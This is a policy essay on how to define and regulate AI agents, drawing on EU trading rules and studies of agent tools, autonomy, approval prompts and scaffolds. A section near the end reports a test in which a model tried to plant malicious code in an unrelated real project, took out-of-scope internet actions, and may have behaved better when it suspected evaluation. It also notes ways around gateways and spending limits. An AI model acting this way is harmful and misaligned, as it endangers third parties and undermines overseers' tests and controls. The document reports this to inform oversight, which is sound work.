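Payment networks are the closest equivalent to a trading venue. They process every card payment, they use a common unit, and the card issuer can decline a transaction regardless of the agent's software. A law could require a separate card number for each agent, so that the issuer could set a lower limit on its purchases and cancel its card without cancelling the customer's. But the issuer sees only the merchant and the amount, so it can stop a €4,000 purchase but cannot tell when an agent has bought a cheaper concert ticket for a different night than the customer wanted.

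Other actions could pass through a tool gateway, software that sits between an agent and its tools. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the gateway sends the details of each tool call to a separate program that applies the operator's rules. An example policy lets the agent read within its own area and propose changes to approved repositories, but requires a person's approval for disruptive actions on live systems. It blocks outright any request to reduce a service to zero running copies. The gateway also logs each call and limits how many an agent can make.

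*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for similar controls, explains what makes a gateway reliable. If the network sends all tool traffic through the gateway, the agent's own code cannot bypass it, and if the gateway breaks down, tool calls fail instead of going through unchecked. The gateway's coverage is strong for calls that use a standard protocol but weaker for other actions. For example, an agent that can run code may write a program that contacts a website directly, unless the network blocks that too.

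A gateway also belongs to the operator, who writes its rules. It is therefore equivalent to an investment firm's own pre-trade controls and does not replace the venue's independent check. Lawmakers could still require operators to have a gateway, much as RTS 6 requires firms to have pre-trade controls, and an inspector could test whether it refuses forbidden calls. But if the operator configures it badly, there may be no other check to stop those calls.

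### Who is the operator?

MiFID II's duties fall on investment firms, which need a licence and which a supervisor can find, inspect and fine, whereas almost anyone can run an agent. The draft assigns the duties to the operator, meaning whoever runs the scaffold, because that party can set permissions, keep the log and stop the loop. A company is the operator if it hosts a shopping agent on its own servers and customers add their payment cards, and an employer is the operator if it installs a coding agent on staff computers. A hobbyist who downloads the same coding agent and runs it at home is also an operator, and it would be unreasonable to require an annual validation report from them.

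The law could exempt private individuals, as Article 17 of MiFID II in effect does, but it would then not cover a hobbyist's agent that sends a million emails. The rules on direct electronic access suggest a way to close this gap. *Authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms* requires a firm that lets clients send orders under its trading code to assess those clients first, limit what they can do and monitor their trading, and it prohibits access without such controls. The European Commission's RTS 6 also requires the firm to give each client a unique identification code and be able to stop the client's orders. The firm has these duties even if it does no algorithmic trading itself, because its clients might.

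Banks, email providers and cloud companies could have similar duties when customers connect agents to their services. The hobbyist would not need a licence, but the email provider would have to identify the agent, cap its messages and be able to cut it off. The duties would fall on companies that regulators can find, but those companies would also have a reason to refuse small customers or favour their own agents. The duties would not cover an agent that acts only on its owner's computer.

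Even where a single operator exists, it may know little about the system it runs. Reed and colleagues describe a chain in which developers know their model's limitations but not how people will use it. Those who adapt the model for a particular purpose are often smaller and less technically capable. The final user understands the task but perhaps not the faults that others have found. A risk may stay hidden because a supplier treats it as confidential or has not noticed it, or because it arises only when several companies' products work together.

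*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides the same chain into a coordinating wrapper (roughly the scaffold), a language model provider and independent tools. It makes the wrapper ultimately responsible for protecting the user, including by rejecting results when a tool misreports what it has done. This makes technical sense because every model output and tool result passes through the wrapper, but a law would have to name the company behind it, since software cannot pay a fine. The paper is less convincing when it gives the end user final responsibility for using the chain at all, because someone who buys a shopping agent cannot test three companies' software.

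Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible and add duties for the others according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Under ESMA's stricter approach to bought-in trading software, the trading firm alone is responsible. A bank can negotiate a contract that gives it the information it needs, but a shop with five employees cannot do so with a large AI company. A law on agents would therefore have to impose some duties directly on suppliers, such as documenting known faults and announcing model changes.

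Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gap between what providers and deployers know, and that disclosure duties do not solve the problem of many hands. This is a serious objection to testing requirements, because an operator cannot design good tests for faults it doesn't know about. It matters less for limits and blocks, because a €100 cap on a card works whether or not the shop understands the model, and the operator can withdraw an agent's access without knowing why it misbehaved.

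### Splitting the loop

A company could try to avoid the definition by splitting an agent into products that each seem to fall outside it. Suppose one company sells a planner, a model that writes a list of payments in a standard format but takes no action. A second company sells a program with no model in it that reads such lists and makes the payments. A customer then connects the two with a few lines of code.

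The draft works better here than a definition that treats an "AI agent" as a product. Its exclusion covers a system that only passes on what *a person or fixed code* has set. Here a model has set the payees and the amounts, so the exclusion does not apply, and the joined system is agentic regardless of who made its parts. The customer who runs it is the operator. ESMA takes a similar approach when one trading company executes orders that another company's algorithm initiated.

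A list of payments looks the same whether a clerk or a model wrote it, so the second company may not know which did. MiFID II addresses a related problem by requiring firms to flag orders that an algorithm generates. A similar rule could require planners to label their output, and the payment program could apply tighter limits to labelled lists. Some people would remove the label, but that would at least be a clear breach.

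An agent can also divide a task among other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure, uses "replicant" for an agent created by another agent, and "collection" for an agent and all the agents acting under its authority. It points out that an agent can currently create replicants without anyone registering them or recording the authority under which each one acts, and that the responsible person may not know they exist.

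An agent's ability to create other agents undermines any limit that applies to one agent at a time. If a shopping agent has a limit of €200 and creates five more with the same limit, the six can spend €1,200 together. The limit has to apply to the whole group. Trading rules already apply this idea by requiring firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order. ESMA also expects hard blocks to stop traders from splitting a blocked order into smaller ones that pass.

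Under RTS 6, a firm whose client passes on its market access to clients of its own must be able to tell the different streams of orders apart, though it need not know who is behind each one. A payment provider or tool gateway could do the same for agents by requiring every new agent to carry its parent's identifier. It would then only have to add up what the agents spent, without understanding how they had divided the work.

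This depends on the parent's scaffold creating the new agents, or at least recording them. If an agent opens an account with another company and starts an agent there, the identifiers may no longer link the two. Each company would then be the operator of its own agent, with its own limits, but nobody would see the combined total.

### Separate definitions by sector

Another answer to these problems is to give up on a general definition. MiFID II defined only algorithmic trading, where lawmakers already had a unit, a gate and a licensed firm. Payments also have all three. A payments law could call a payment *automated* when a computer algorithm determines whether to make it, or determines its payee, amount or timing. The law could place duties on the bank or payment firm that carries out the payment.

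Such a definition would cover the invoice pipeline and the shopping agent's purchases. It could also drop the word "model" to cover the retry script, because a broad definition would be manageable within one sector. Standing orders would fall under it too unless the drafters excluded them by name, as MiFID II does with simple routers. A maximum payment value would have an obvious meaning, and the bank could enforce it.

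Even in a licensed sector, the rules may not cover agents. US supervisors replaced their older guidance on model risk in April 2026, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that the two new documents exclude generative and agentic AI, describing them as novel and fast-changing. Sector rules also suit general-purpose agents badly, because an agent may book a flight, write to a customer and change a database in one task. Its operator would have to comply with several definitions, and three regulators might each see only one step that looks harmless.

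The coding agent is the hardest case for this approach. Its shell commands belong to no sector and have no common unit, no outside checkpoint and often no licensed operator. Lawmakers could use sector definitions for payments and other activities that already have an outside checkpoint, and a general definition like the draft for the rest. The rest would include the actions whose worst case is hardest to calculate, so the general law would have to rely less on numerical limits and more on permissions, logs, reversible environments and the ability to stop the agent.

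## What can be observed in AI agents already in use

The draft definition in the previous section depends on facts that an operator can look up, such as which tools a system has and whether anyone must approve its actions, but a regulator or researcher usually has to start from what companies publish. If nobody outside a company can check these facts, the company can classify its system however it likes. Several research teams have tried to observe these features, and their results also give a rough idea of how many systems a structural definition would cover.

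### The tools that developers publish

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, studied tools published for the Model Context Protocol, the standard that Robinhood's customers use to connect their agents. Developers package one or more tools in a "server", a small program that an agent can call. Stein searched GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and Smithery, a registry of such servers, and found 73,338 possible entries. Stein then removed duplicates, entries that no user had starred and entries that did not clearly describe any tools, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Developers created them between November 2024 and February 2026.

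A language model then sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action tools. Only action tools change anything outside the system. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning sorted samples without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with it 81% of the time.

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
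| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Most published tools therefore change nothing, but action tools, which do make changes, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Tools for operating a web browser or a whole computer accounted for most of the increase.

A structural definition would cover a larger share of systems than the share of tools in the middle column, about a third, because one action tool is enough to bring a system into scope and most agents have several tools. Of the 19,388 servers, 11,174 (57.6%) include at least one action tool. If a developer connected an agent to three servers picked at random, the chance that none of them would include an action tool would be about 8% (0.424³). Developers don't pick servers at random, so this figure is only illustrative.

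The Bank of England, which collaborated on Stein's project, could use this kind of monitoring to follow the growth in payment tools without inspecting companies. Stein found that the number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards cryptocurrency. Finance also had far more action tools than Stein's overall pattern would suggest for occupations in which mistakes have serious consequences.

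The download figures are weaker evidence than the tool counts. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download data, and had to assume that each download of a server meant one use of every tool on it. A download counts once whether the agent calls the tool a thousand times or never. Public registries omit private tools, such as a payment tool that a bank builds for its own staff, and they over-represent programmers, since servers for software and IT work account for 90% of downloads. By February 2026, 62% of new servers showed signs that an AI coding agent had helped to write them, and Stein expects public monitoring to stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as they need them.

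Even a complete tool list would provide only half the information needed to apply the draft definition's stricter tier. Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on its configuration, so an official would also have to see its settings.

### Scoring autonomy from the code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) proposed reading those settings from the scaffold's code, without running the agent. They tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for agents. Three researchers scored each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two of the attributes concern the impact an agent can have, and the other three concern oversight.

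The scores for two of the applications illustrate the method. AutoGen Studio is a flexible platform where users build their own agents, while GraphRag_Ollama is a narrower application for reasoning over data.

| Attribute | What the inspector looks for | AutoGen Studio | GraphRag_Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Can the agent run any code, or only use set tools? | Higher | Middle |
| Environment | Does the code run in a sealed-off container, with limits on access? | Higher | Lower |
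| Orchestration | Is there a cap on the number of rounds? | Middle | Lower |
| Human in the loop | Is the setting for human input "always", "terminate" or "never"? | Higher | Lower |
| Observability | Does the software keep logs, or show the user explanations? | Middle | Middle |

AutoGen Studio can run arbitrary code directly on the user's machine and continue without human input. It caps the number of rounds and keeps logs, so its other two scores are in the middle. Cihon and colleagues don't add the scores together, which is sensible because good logs don't make up for unlimited access.

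All of this comes from a few lines of code. An inspector can find the human-input setting in minutes, and two inspectors should read it the same way. The raters agreed reasonably well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they scored only 0.30 on actions, partly because developers add their own tools on top of the framework. This is a difficulty for a structural definition, which depends most on what a system can do to the outside world.

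Stein's validators agreed much more closely (0.7) when they sorted tools into perception, reasoning and action. An official would probably get more consistent results by listing a system's tools and classifying each one than by judging the whole application. The validators agreed far less (0.3) on whether a server gave access to an open-ended environment, such as the whole web, or to a narrow one. The stricter tier relies on that distinction, so a statute should name the tools it means, such as browser control and code execution, rather than leave inspectors to decide what "open-ended" covers.

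Code inspection also has a limit that better raters would not remove. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. The answer depends on which actions the agent takes before seeking approval, and the approval setting doesn't record them.

A regulator would also need the code. Open-source applications were an easy place to start, but most leading agents are closed products. The CFTC's experience with Regulation AT suggests that companies would oppose giving regulators the power to demand source code. A narrower power to inspect permission settings and tool lists would let a regulator see most of what these five attributes measure, while exposing fewer trade secrets.

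### What developers disclose

For closed products, outsiders have to rely on documentation. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected what the public could find out about leading agents at the end of 2025. They declined to define an agent, but they needed a rule for choosing which products to include, and much of that rule is structural. A product had to:

- carry out most of a task without the user, who might still make the critical decisions
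- pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own
- choose between tools and have write access to a computer
- cope with vague instructions and new tasks.

Each candidate also had to be important (for example, because its developer was worth at least $1 billion), publicly available, ready to use and suitable for general purposes. Of the 95 candidates, 30 qualified: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents.

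Anyone with an account could check the requirements for tool calls and write access in a demonstration. The last requirement is closer to a test of capability, as is the condition that the product make its three calls *reliably*. A weak model in the same scaffold might fail both. The index therefore shows that outsiders can apply a mostly structural rule, but not that a purely structural rule would have selected the same 30 products.

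Seven of the researchers then looked for 45 facts about each product, or 1,350 in all, and found no information for 227 of them. The gaps were concentrated in safety, where 135 of 240 entries were empty, compared with 92 of the other 1,110, or about 8%. An outsider can usually find out which models and tools a product uses and when it asks for approval, but is more likely than not to find no answer to a question about safety. This favors a structural definition, because a law that depended on safety test results would often be impossible to apply using public information.

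However, Staufer and colleagues recorded what companies said about their products and did not test those claims. Twenty products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four others run autonomously with no documented way to do so, but that doesn't prove they lack one. Only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments when the researchers asked them to check the entries.

Documentation also describes a product, while a structural definition has to classify a system as somebody uses it. The index grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only watches. Browser agents operate at levels 4 and 5. Business platforms operate at levels 1 and 2 while an employee is designing an agent, but often at levels 3 to 5 once the agent is running. On HubSpot's platform, actions require approval by default, but a customer can set an agent to start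 automatically when a database changes and run without approval. Readers cannot tell from HubSpot's manual which customers have done this.

People on the receiving end of an agent's actions often know even less. Six of the 30 products identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary browser would, and 21 have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Only one of them, ChatGPT Agent, has anything like the flag that MiFID II requires on algorithmic orders. It signs its requests with a cryptographic signature that websites can verify.

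### How long agents run, and who steps in

The company that supplies an agent can see how people use it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on samples of 998,481 tool calls by systems that customers had built on Anthropic's models and about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For this study, Anthropic defined an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, because researchers could apply that definition to the data.

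The median Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts work until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. A legal threshold of 30 minutes would therefore have covered fewer than one turn in a thousand in October and more than one in a thousand by January.

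Running time is also becoming a poor measure of how much an agent does unsupervised, because users run several agents at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of the company's own users were regularly generating more than 60 hours of agent work per day, which does not require any single run to be long.

Anthropic found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with every action automatically approved in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic attributes these changes to people watching for trouble instead of approving each step.

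That is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and in another 17% they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

Among customers' own systems, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way. The true figure is probably lower, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement that wasn't there. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, so a law that exempted supervised agents would tend to exempt the ones doing simple work. But the involvement counted here could be as slight as a single instruction, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone reviewed the work later.

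The data also show that a model's supplier knows little about the systems built on it. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate calls from a customer's agent into one session. It found a group of agents trading cryptocurrency with little human direction, but could not determine whether the trades were real. An official would have to ask the operator to find out, which is a reason to give the operator the main duties.

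The data cover one company's users, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the results before relying on them. Anthropic also sells the product it is studying, so it has a commercial interest in advising governments not to require approval of every action. Even so, the evidence on what approval achieves supports that advice.

### What an approval is worth

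Claude Code's users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Suppose a law covered unsupervised agents but exempted those whose users approve each action. At this rate, if an exempt agent asked permission for 100 actions, 93 would go ahead unchanged, while an unsupervised agent would carry out all 100. The law would therefore treat the two agents differently even though they mostly do the same things.

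The acceptance rate does not prove that people are careless. If 93% of an agent's proposed actions are sensible, a perfectly attentive user would accept 93% of them. To judge how careful people are, we need to know how often they refuse bad actions, which the acceptance rate doesn't measure.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, which included actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Some approved actions one by one, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions. The participants were not protecting their own files or money, so they may have paid less attention than they would in real life.

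Salerno and colleagues also surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (some gave more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves as more diligent than they are, so they are probably less careful than these figures suggest. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which suggests that they direct their attention at least partly to the requests that need it.

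Reading an approval prompt carefully may not help much if the prompt is uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that problems with user review were a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Such prompts are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in live products show only the raw command on a single line.

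"Supervised" can also mean different things. Some products let a user approve a whole session in advance, while others request approval only when the agent tries to leave a restricted workspace. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI snapshot in which only 720 of 10,000 actions would have required a person's approval. A drafter who exempted supervised agents would have to decide whether arrangements like these count as supervision, and developers would build only the minimum the law accepted.

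Approval still has value. Users refuse 7% of Claude Code's requests, and some of those refusals must prevent real damage. A law could reasonably require an agent to get approval before deleting a database, and to state in the prompt what will be lost. But approval works better as a requirement for systems the law covers than as grounds for exemption, because a regulator can then set standards for how it is done.

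### A minority of uses, but most leading products

Whether a structural definition would single out a minority of AI systems depends on what one counts. Few individuals use the most obviously agentic products. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of OpenAI's individual users used Codex, its agent for coding and other work, in a 28-day period in June 2026. Among users at organisations, 17.3% did, up from almost nothing in August 2025.

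The results differ if one counts the text that the models produce. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), Codex accounted for 16.5% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT for individuals, 63% for organisations and 99.8% for OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's staff are an extreme case because they have cheap access and plenty of training, and their work is close to the product. But in ordinary companies too, a minority of users already generates most of the output through an agent.

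Counting products gives the broadest result. The AI Agent Index includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because they can now act through tools. The draft definition would cover such an assistant even if a customer used it only to write birthday greetings. Many customers rarely use these tools. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, 9% of active users at typical firms used plugins in a given week, compared with 21% at the heaviest-using firms.

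So the structural features still pick out a minority of users, but no longer a minority of leading products. A law that classified products would soon cover most of them, much as ESMA describes finance, where professional trading without algorithms is the exception. A law that classified systems by how they are configured would be narrower, because it would exclude an employer that had switched off every tool that can act. That is a good reason to base the definition on the operator's settings, even though outsiders can see a product's documentation much more easily.

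The stricter tier would probably not stay small either, because more agents are moving towards meeting its conditions. Open-ended tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads in Stein's data, and experienced Claude Code users skip approvals in over 40% of sessions.

The narrowest category in these data is irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, which made up only 0.8% of the tool calls Anthropic examined. Irreversibility would still be a poor test for classifying whole systems, because many busy agents would eventually take such an action. If these actions were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. The actual distribution is uneven, since a coding agent, for example, may never email anyone. It would make more sense to attach a duty to the action itself, such as requiring confirmation and a detailed record each time. The operator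 would then need to know in advance which tools can act irreversibly, whereas Anthropic's figure comes from a model's judgement of each call in context.

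## Experiments on whether structure or capability drives risk

MiFID II's definition does not depend on how sophisticated a trading algorithm is, nor does the draft definition of agentic AI depend on how capable the model is. The losses at Knight and Citigroup show that simple software can do great harm, but not whether more capable software in the same position would do more harm. With AI agents, researchers can test this by changing the model while keeping the scaffold fixed, or changing the scaffold while keeping the model fixed.

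### One set-up, many models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete on their own. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and has timed real experts on over a third of the tasks. It uses each model's success rates to calculate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Every model runs in the same simple scaffold with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task, so differences between models' results cannot be due to the scaffold or the token budget.

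Those differences are very large. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model from the same company, completed on every attempt all six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours. The draft definition puts both agents in the same category because both run commands chosen by a model.

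*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports a similar pattern on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. With 10 million tokens each, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, though with more tokens. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results do not show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

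They also measure ability, and an able model does harm only if it uses that ability against someone. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario with simulated tools, so that nothing reached the real internet. Seven models resumed the task from a summary of the original run. Six often went ahead with the attack, while Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, did not.

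The researchers also wrote 100 new scenarios, each a simulated hacking exercise with a permitted target. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise and, when it did not, what explanation appeared in its written reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|---|
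| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

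Across models, the rate ranges from 60% to zero on the same scenarios. This is strong evidence that the model matters, but it doesn't simply support a capability threshold, because a model's tendencies are a separate factor from its capabilities. Mythos 5 attempted delivery 200 times as often as its successor, Mythos 5.1, yet a threshold based on training compute or test scores would probably treat the two much alike. The rate rose with each release among OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's later models attacked less than Mythos 5.

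The last column suggests that the two factors interact. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because it ran into practical obstacles or expected to. A more capable model with the same inclination might get past them. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the rate rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 to its successors.

The low rates are hard to interpret because the newer Anthropic models may have suspected a test and behaved well for that reason. They raised the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the low rates, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were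 merely cautious. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may therefore have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt.

The starting point seems to matter as well. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 often attacked in the replay but almost never in the new scenarios. The replay began when the original run was about to submit the malicious code, whereas the new scenarios began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the exercise. An agent may be more likely to finish an attack already under way than to start one. If so, even a test of the exact model and scaffold in use could miss the risk, because an agent collects text as it works and the test may not include the text that leads to an attack.

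### One model, many scaffolds

Most experiments that change the scaffold measure how well agents program. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real software problems, and an agent solves one if its repair passes hidden tests. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs with a statistical model that adds up separate contributions:

log-odds of success = model + scaffold + pairing − difficulty of the task

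The "pairing" term covers anything specific to one combination of model and scaffold, such as a scaffold that its developers tuned for one company's models. It also includes random variation between runs.

The public results are poorly suited to separating the model's effect from the scaffold's, because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. Bulut therefore used 35 runs in which 10 models and 10 scaffolds overlap. In those runs, the model accounts for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14%, and the particular pairing of the two for 5%. With so few runs, the model's share could be anywhere from 54% to 93%. There is much more overlap in the results for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, where the model accounts for 91% of the variance and the scaffold for 5%.

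These percentages understate the scaffold's importance because variance squares the differences. In the SWE-bench comparison, the variance among models is about six times that among scaffolds, but the standard deviation is only about two and a half times as large. If an average agent solves a task half the time, then by Bulut's estimates a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise its chance to about 72%, and a model one standard deviation better would raise it to about 91%.

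*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined results from the same benchmark and found a more even balance between the effects of scaffold and model. When a model appears in at least two scaffolds, its best and worst scores are typically 15.6 percentage points apart. When a scaffold appears with several models, the typical gap is 12.0 points. The two analyses may disagree because teams tend to try a scaffold with a few strong models from the same period, which differ little from each other, whereas Bulut's estimate also reflects differences between old and new models. Some of the 15.6 points is noise or unrecorded change, since repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold typically differed by 5.4 points. Neither analysis shows cause and effect, because developers choose models and scaffolds together.

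A direct experiment avoids that problem, but the available one is small. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of three models in four scaffolds, with only one setting changed between runs, on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. For GPT-4o, the choice of scaffold changed the score by up to 0.267, or 4 of the 15 tasks, but random variation between identical runs could account for about 2 of those. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a larger effect from an earlier study, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified when developers made little effort to draw out its abilities and 62.2% when they made more.

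The scaffold's effect also depends on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement is 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce scientific results, but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, where agents use websites. Both estimates are uncertain, but the second suggests that a ranking of models in one browser agent might be nearly useless for another. A regulator would therefore have trouble finding a meaningful score for sorting browser agents by the capability of their models.

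For a structural definition, what an agent does matters more than how often it succeeds. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that changing only the scaffold can sharply change what an agent does. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 got its answer by looking at an image of a chart in 3% of runs in Claude Code and 62% in CORE-Agent, another scaffold. For GPT-5.4, the share rose from 1% in OpenAI's Codex to 56% in CORE-Agent. Two agents with the same model can therefore reach similar scores by different methods. This difference is harmless on a benchmark, but in a company one method might involve only reading a file, while the other involves running unfamiliar code.

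### Budgets and permissions

An operator can also make an agent more powerful by letting it run for longer, without changing its model or tools. In AISI's multi-step attack scenarios, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the operator. In a separate set of tests, agents solved about 8% of tasks only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

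A token budget is part of an agent's configuration, so an official can check it as easily as a list of tools. The draft definition's stricter tier ignores this budget, so the operator of a coding agent could multiply the agent's token budget by ten and stay in the same legal category.

Most of these experiments measure success at assigned tasks, so they don't show how much permissions change the amount of harm. The July incident is informative, although it wasn't a controlled experiment. AISI's *Incident Report* says AISI was running hacking exercises with open internet access and some safety filters off. XenoSpectrum counts 122 runs by seven models, with 19 actions on the real internet that were outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, and the other five models took none.

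Misbehaviour depended heavily on the choice of model, but all 19 actions needed the open internet connection. If AISI had blocked outside traffic, Mythos 5 might have made the same attempts, but they would have failed. AISI has since cut internet access in this kind of exercise. An enforced block on access can nearly eliminate a risk whatever the model's abilities or inclinations, provided the block holds.

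This also helps to explain why ignoring sophistication works better in trading. A trading algorithm can only send, change and cancel orders. A more sophisticated one may choose better or more damaging orders, but the same limits on price and quantity apply. An agent whose only tool is a payment card with a daily limit is much the same, because the limit caps the loss whichever model it uses.

When an agent can run commands, what it can reach depends partly on what its model can work out. In AISI's network test, the weak model completed only one or two steps, while the strong model, with the same tools and permissions, reached computers that the weak one never found. Capability therefore matters most to risk when an agent has open-ended tools.

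### When many agents trade at once

Tests of single agents cannot show how thousands of them would behave together in a market. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, is simulating this with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank. Its *Project Logos* (2026) puts language-model agents in charge of investment portfolios in an artificial market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers plan to vary the conditions and observe how the agents interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints. They want to learn what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike.

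The Project Logos page, last updated in June 2026, lists the work as ongoing and reports no findings yet, including on which design features drive herding. Breeden has said the work could also test remedies, such as building public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

Earlier laboratory studies are mildly reassuring about one kind of herding, in which traders ignore their own information and copy the crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a preliminary paper, the US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic investor experiments using language models in place of people, and found that the models herded less than people did. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language-model traders relied more on an asset's underlying value than human traders do, and did not produce the same large price bubbles.

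But agents that share a model may act alike without copying one another. The second study also suggests this risk, since the models wrote less varied strategies than people did.

Even a weak resemblance has a large effect when there are many agents. Suppose 50,000 agents each buy or sell shares in one company, and that each agent's net purchase varies around zero with a standard deviation of €1,000. If their decisions are independent, most of the trades cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is

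√50,000 × €1,000 ≈ €224,000.

If the correlation between any two agents is 0.1, it rises to about €15.8 million, roughly 70 times as much. Every agent has the same tools, limits and model capability in both cases, so neither a structural definition nor a capability score for individual agents would reveal the difference. Project Logos may eventually help supervisors measure how similarly agents respond.

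### Structure for scope, capability for strictness

The experiments support using structure to decide which systems a law covers, since even the most capable model needs tools and permissions to act. But they don't support giving every covered system the same duties, because replacing a weak model with a strong one may greatly increase what can go wrong even if the scaffold stays the same.

MiFID II's RTS 6 already scales some duties to the complexity of a firm's trading. A law on agents could also scale duties, but make the model an explicit factor. Every covered system would need spending limits, logs and a way to stop the agent. Testing duties for agents with open-ended tools would become stricter as their models became more capable.

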